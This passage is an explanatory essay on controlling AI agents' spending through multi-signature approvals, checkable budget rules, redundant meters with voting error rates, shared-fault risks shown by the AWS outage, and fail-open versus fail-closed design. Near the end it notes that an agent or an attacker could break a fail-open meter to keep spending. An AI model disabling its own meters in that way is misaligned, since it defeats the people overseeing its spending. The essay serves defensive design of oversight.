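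Requiring several signatures doesn't have to make a firm slower. Suppose each manager is available within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others. If two particular managers must both sign, an urgent increase goes through within an hour 64% of the time. If any two of three can sign, this rises to about 90%, compared with 80% for a single manager. The three should not include anyone who directs the agents or writes to the ledger.

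Published rules help most when outsiders can check how an operator applied them. Kroehl proposes that anyone affected by a boundary should be able to repeat the calculation that admitted or excluded them. The firm's budget rule allows this. If the ledger shows $9,990 settled and $8 reserved, the gateway should refuse a call that might cost $2.40, because the total would be $10,000.40. If it refused a call that might cost $1.50, the team leader could prove that the gateway had broken the rule. Mastercard also publishes its rule, but nobody can check decisions made at its "sole discretion" in this way.

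This kind of checking still depends on honest data. Kroehl warns that whoever measures whether a rule's conditions hold can become the new authority, and acknowledges that one organisation still runs MolTrust's registry. Some reasons must also remain secret. Holland & Knight's *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters To Payment Industry* (2026) explains that US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them for suspicious activity.

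An appeal needs a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. WikiLeaks' experience shows that a victory can come too late to prevent most of the harm. The firm could require an answer within two working days and let the affected agents spend a small amount in the meantime, unless someone stopped them because they seemed dangerous. The reviewer could get the figures from the ledger but would still have to judge whether the research deserved its $3,000.

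Switching to another operator is harder when the alternatives depend on the same company. itch.io looked for processors more willing to accept adult games, but any processor that handles Mastercard payments has to follow Mastercard's rules. The firm should check whether a second gateway would depend on the same company as the first, because if both run on one cloud account, the owner of that account can stop both.

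### How many meters should agree

A second meter can also check the first, but the firm has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each meter misses 5% of the requests it should stop and stops 2% of legitimate ones, and that their errors are independent.

If either meter can stop a request, a breach gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. But a legitimate request needs both meters to allow it, so the rate of false stops is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If both meters must agree to stop a request, the rates are 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% for missed breaches and 0.02² = 0.04% for false stops.

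With three meters and a majority vote, a breach gets through if at least two miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

The same calculation with 2% gives a false-stop rate of about 0.12%. The last column applies these rates to 36,000 legitimate calls, about a month's worth for the firm.

| Rule | Breaches missed | Legitimate requests stopped | False stops per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meter | 5% | 2% | 720 |
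| Two meters, either can stop | 0.25% | 3.96% | 1,426 |
| Two meters, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% | 14 |
| Three meters, two must agree | 0.73% | 0.12% | 43 |

With two meters, the firm could let either one stop a call or require both to agree. The better rule depends on how common and how costly breaches are. If the firm had 20 attempted breaches a month, letting either meter stop a call would catch about two more of them than requiring both to agree. It would also stop about 1,400 more legitimate calls, or roughly 740 for each extra breach caught. That would not be worthwhile for a $0.275 code review but might be for large purchases.

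Three meters with a majority vote do better than one on both measures, and the system can continue if one meter crashes and the other two agree. However, the firm has to maintain three meters and a program that counts their votes, and an intruder who controls that program can ignore all three meters.

### How a shared fault undoes the vote

Meters, like approvers that share a model, can make the same mistakes. Suppose each meter still misses 5% of breaches overall, but all the meters miss the same 2% because they use the same outdated price list. Each meter then misses about 3.06% of the remaining breaches. With a majority vote among three, the overall rate is:

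2% + 98% × (3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³) ≈ 2.27%

That is about three times the 0.73% in the table. For two meters that can each stop a request, the rate rises from 0.25% to about 2.09%. Adding more meters cannot bring the rate below 2%, because every meter would miss the same 2% of breaches.

Shared faults also make false stops more common. If each meter still wrongly stops 2% of requests, but half of those errors come from a shared fault, requiring two meters to agree gives a false-stop rate of about 1.01%, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent. A fault like the one in Service Control would be worse, because it could make all the meters stop all requests at once.

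The AWS outage shows how separate copies can fail together. AWS ran three independent copies, in different locations, of a program that updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, its database service. One copy checked that its update was newer than the current one, but was then delayed. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a more recent update. The first copy then relied on its old check and overwrote the newer update. The second copy deleted the old update because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address.

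None of the three copies could repair this, so AWS staff had to intervene. Copies in three locations would have helped if one location had lost power, but all three used the same design and changed the same record. The error resembles the one that let 20 calls spend the same $10, because each program acted on an outdated check.

The firm should therefore check whether its meters share prices, code, administrators or data before it relies on a vote among them. For example, a gateway that copies the provider's token counts adds no independent vote on those counts. If there are three meters, updating them one at a time also helps, because the other two can outvote a meter with a faulty update.

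### When to fail closed and when to fail open

When a meter stops working, it can either block the agent's spending (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). The firm can choose by comparing the harm from stopping the agent with the most the agent could spend or damage before someone repaired the meter.

An agent ordering a $180 office chair should fail closed, meaning that it stops buying when the meter is down. A three-hour outage would delay the chair slightly. If purchases continued without a meter, 20 agents could place thousands of dollars of orders in that time, and some sellers might refuse returns.

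Suppose another agent reads the gas sensors in the firm's warehouse once a minute and warns staff about leaks. Each reading costs $0.02, or $28.80 a day. A missed leak could be far worse than an overspent budget, so the agent should fail open. The firm can give it a separate $30 reserve, usable only for these readings and warnings, to keep it running for about a day while someone repairs the meter. The warehouse should also have a simple gas alarm that works without the agent, the gateway or the internet.

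Some checks on a request can fail open, letting the request through when the check can't be completed, while others fail closed and block it. After its 2025 outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it could still serve requests if one of its checks failed. That is reasonable for a quota, but an identity check that fails open could let in an intruder. MolTrust's system, as Kroehl describes it, fails closed when it can't tell whether someone has withdrawn an agent's permission. The gas agent's gateway could likewise require a valid identity while letting the budget check fail open.

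The firm also has to decide what counts as a failure. AWS designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond successfully. During the October outage, the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours. A meter that suddenly reports a negative total or a cap of $0 may be as broken as one that reports nothing. The gateway should treat such readings as failures and alert a person.

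Failing open also gives an agent, or an attacker directing it, a reason to break the meter. The $30 reserve limits how much they could gain, but only if a person has to approve each refill. If it refilled automatically, they could crash the meter and spend another $30 every day.
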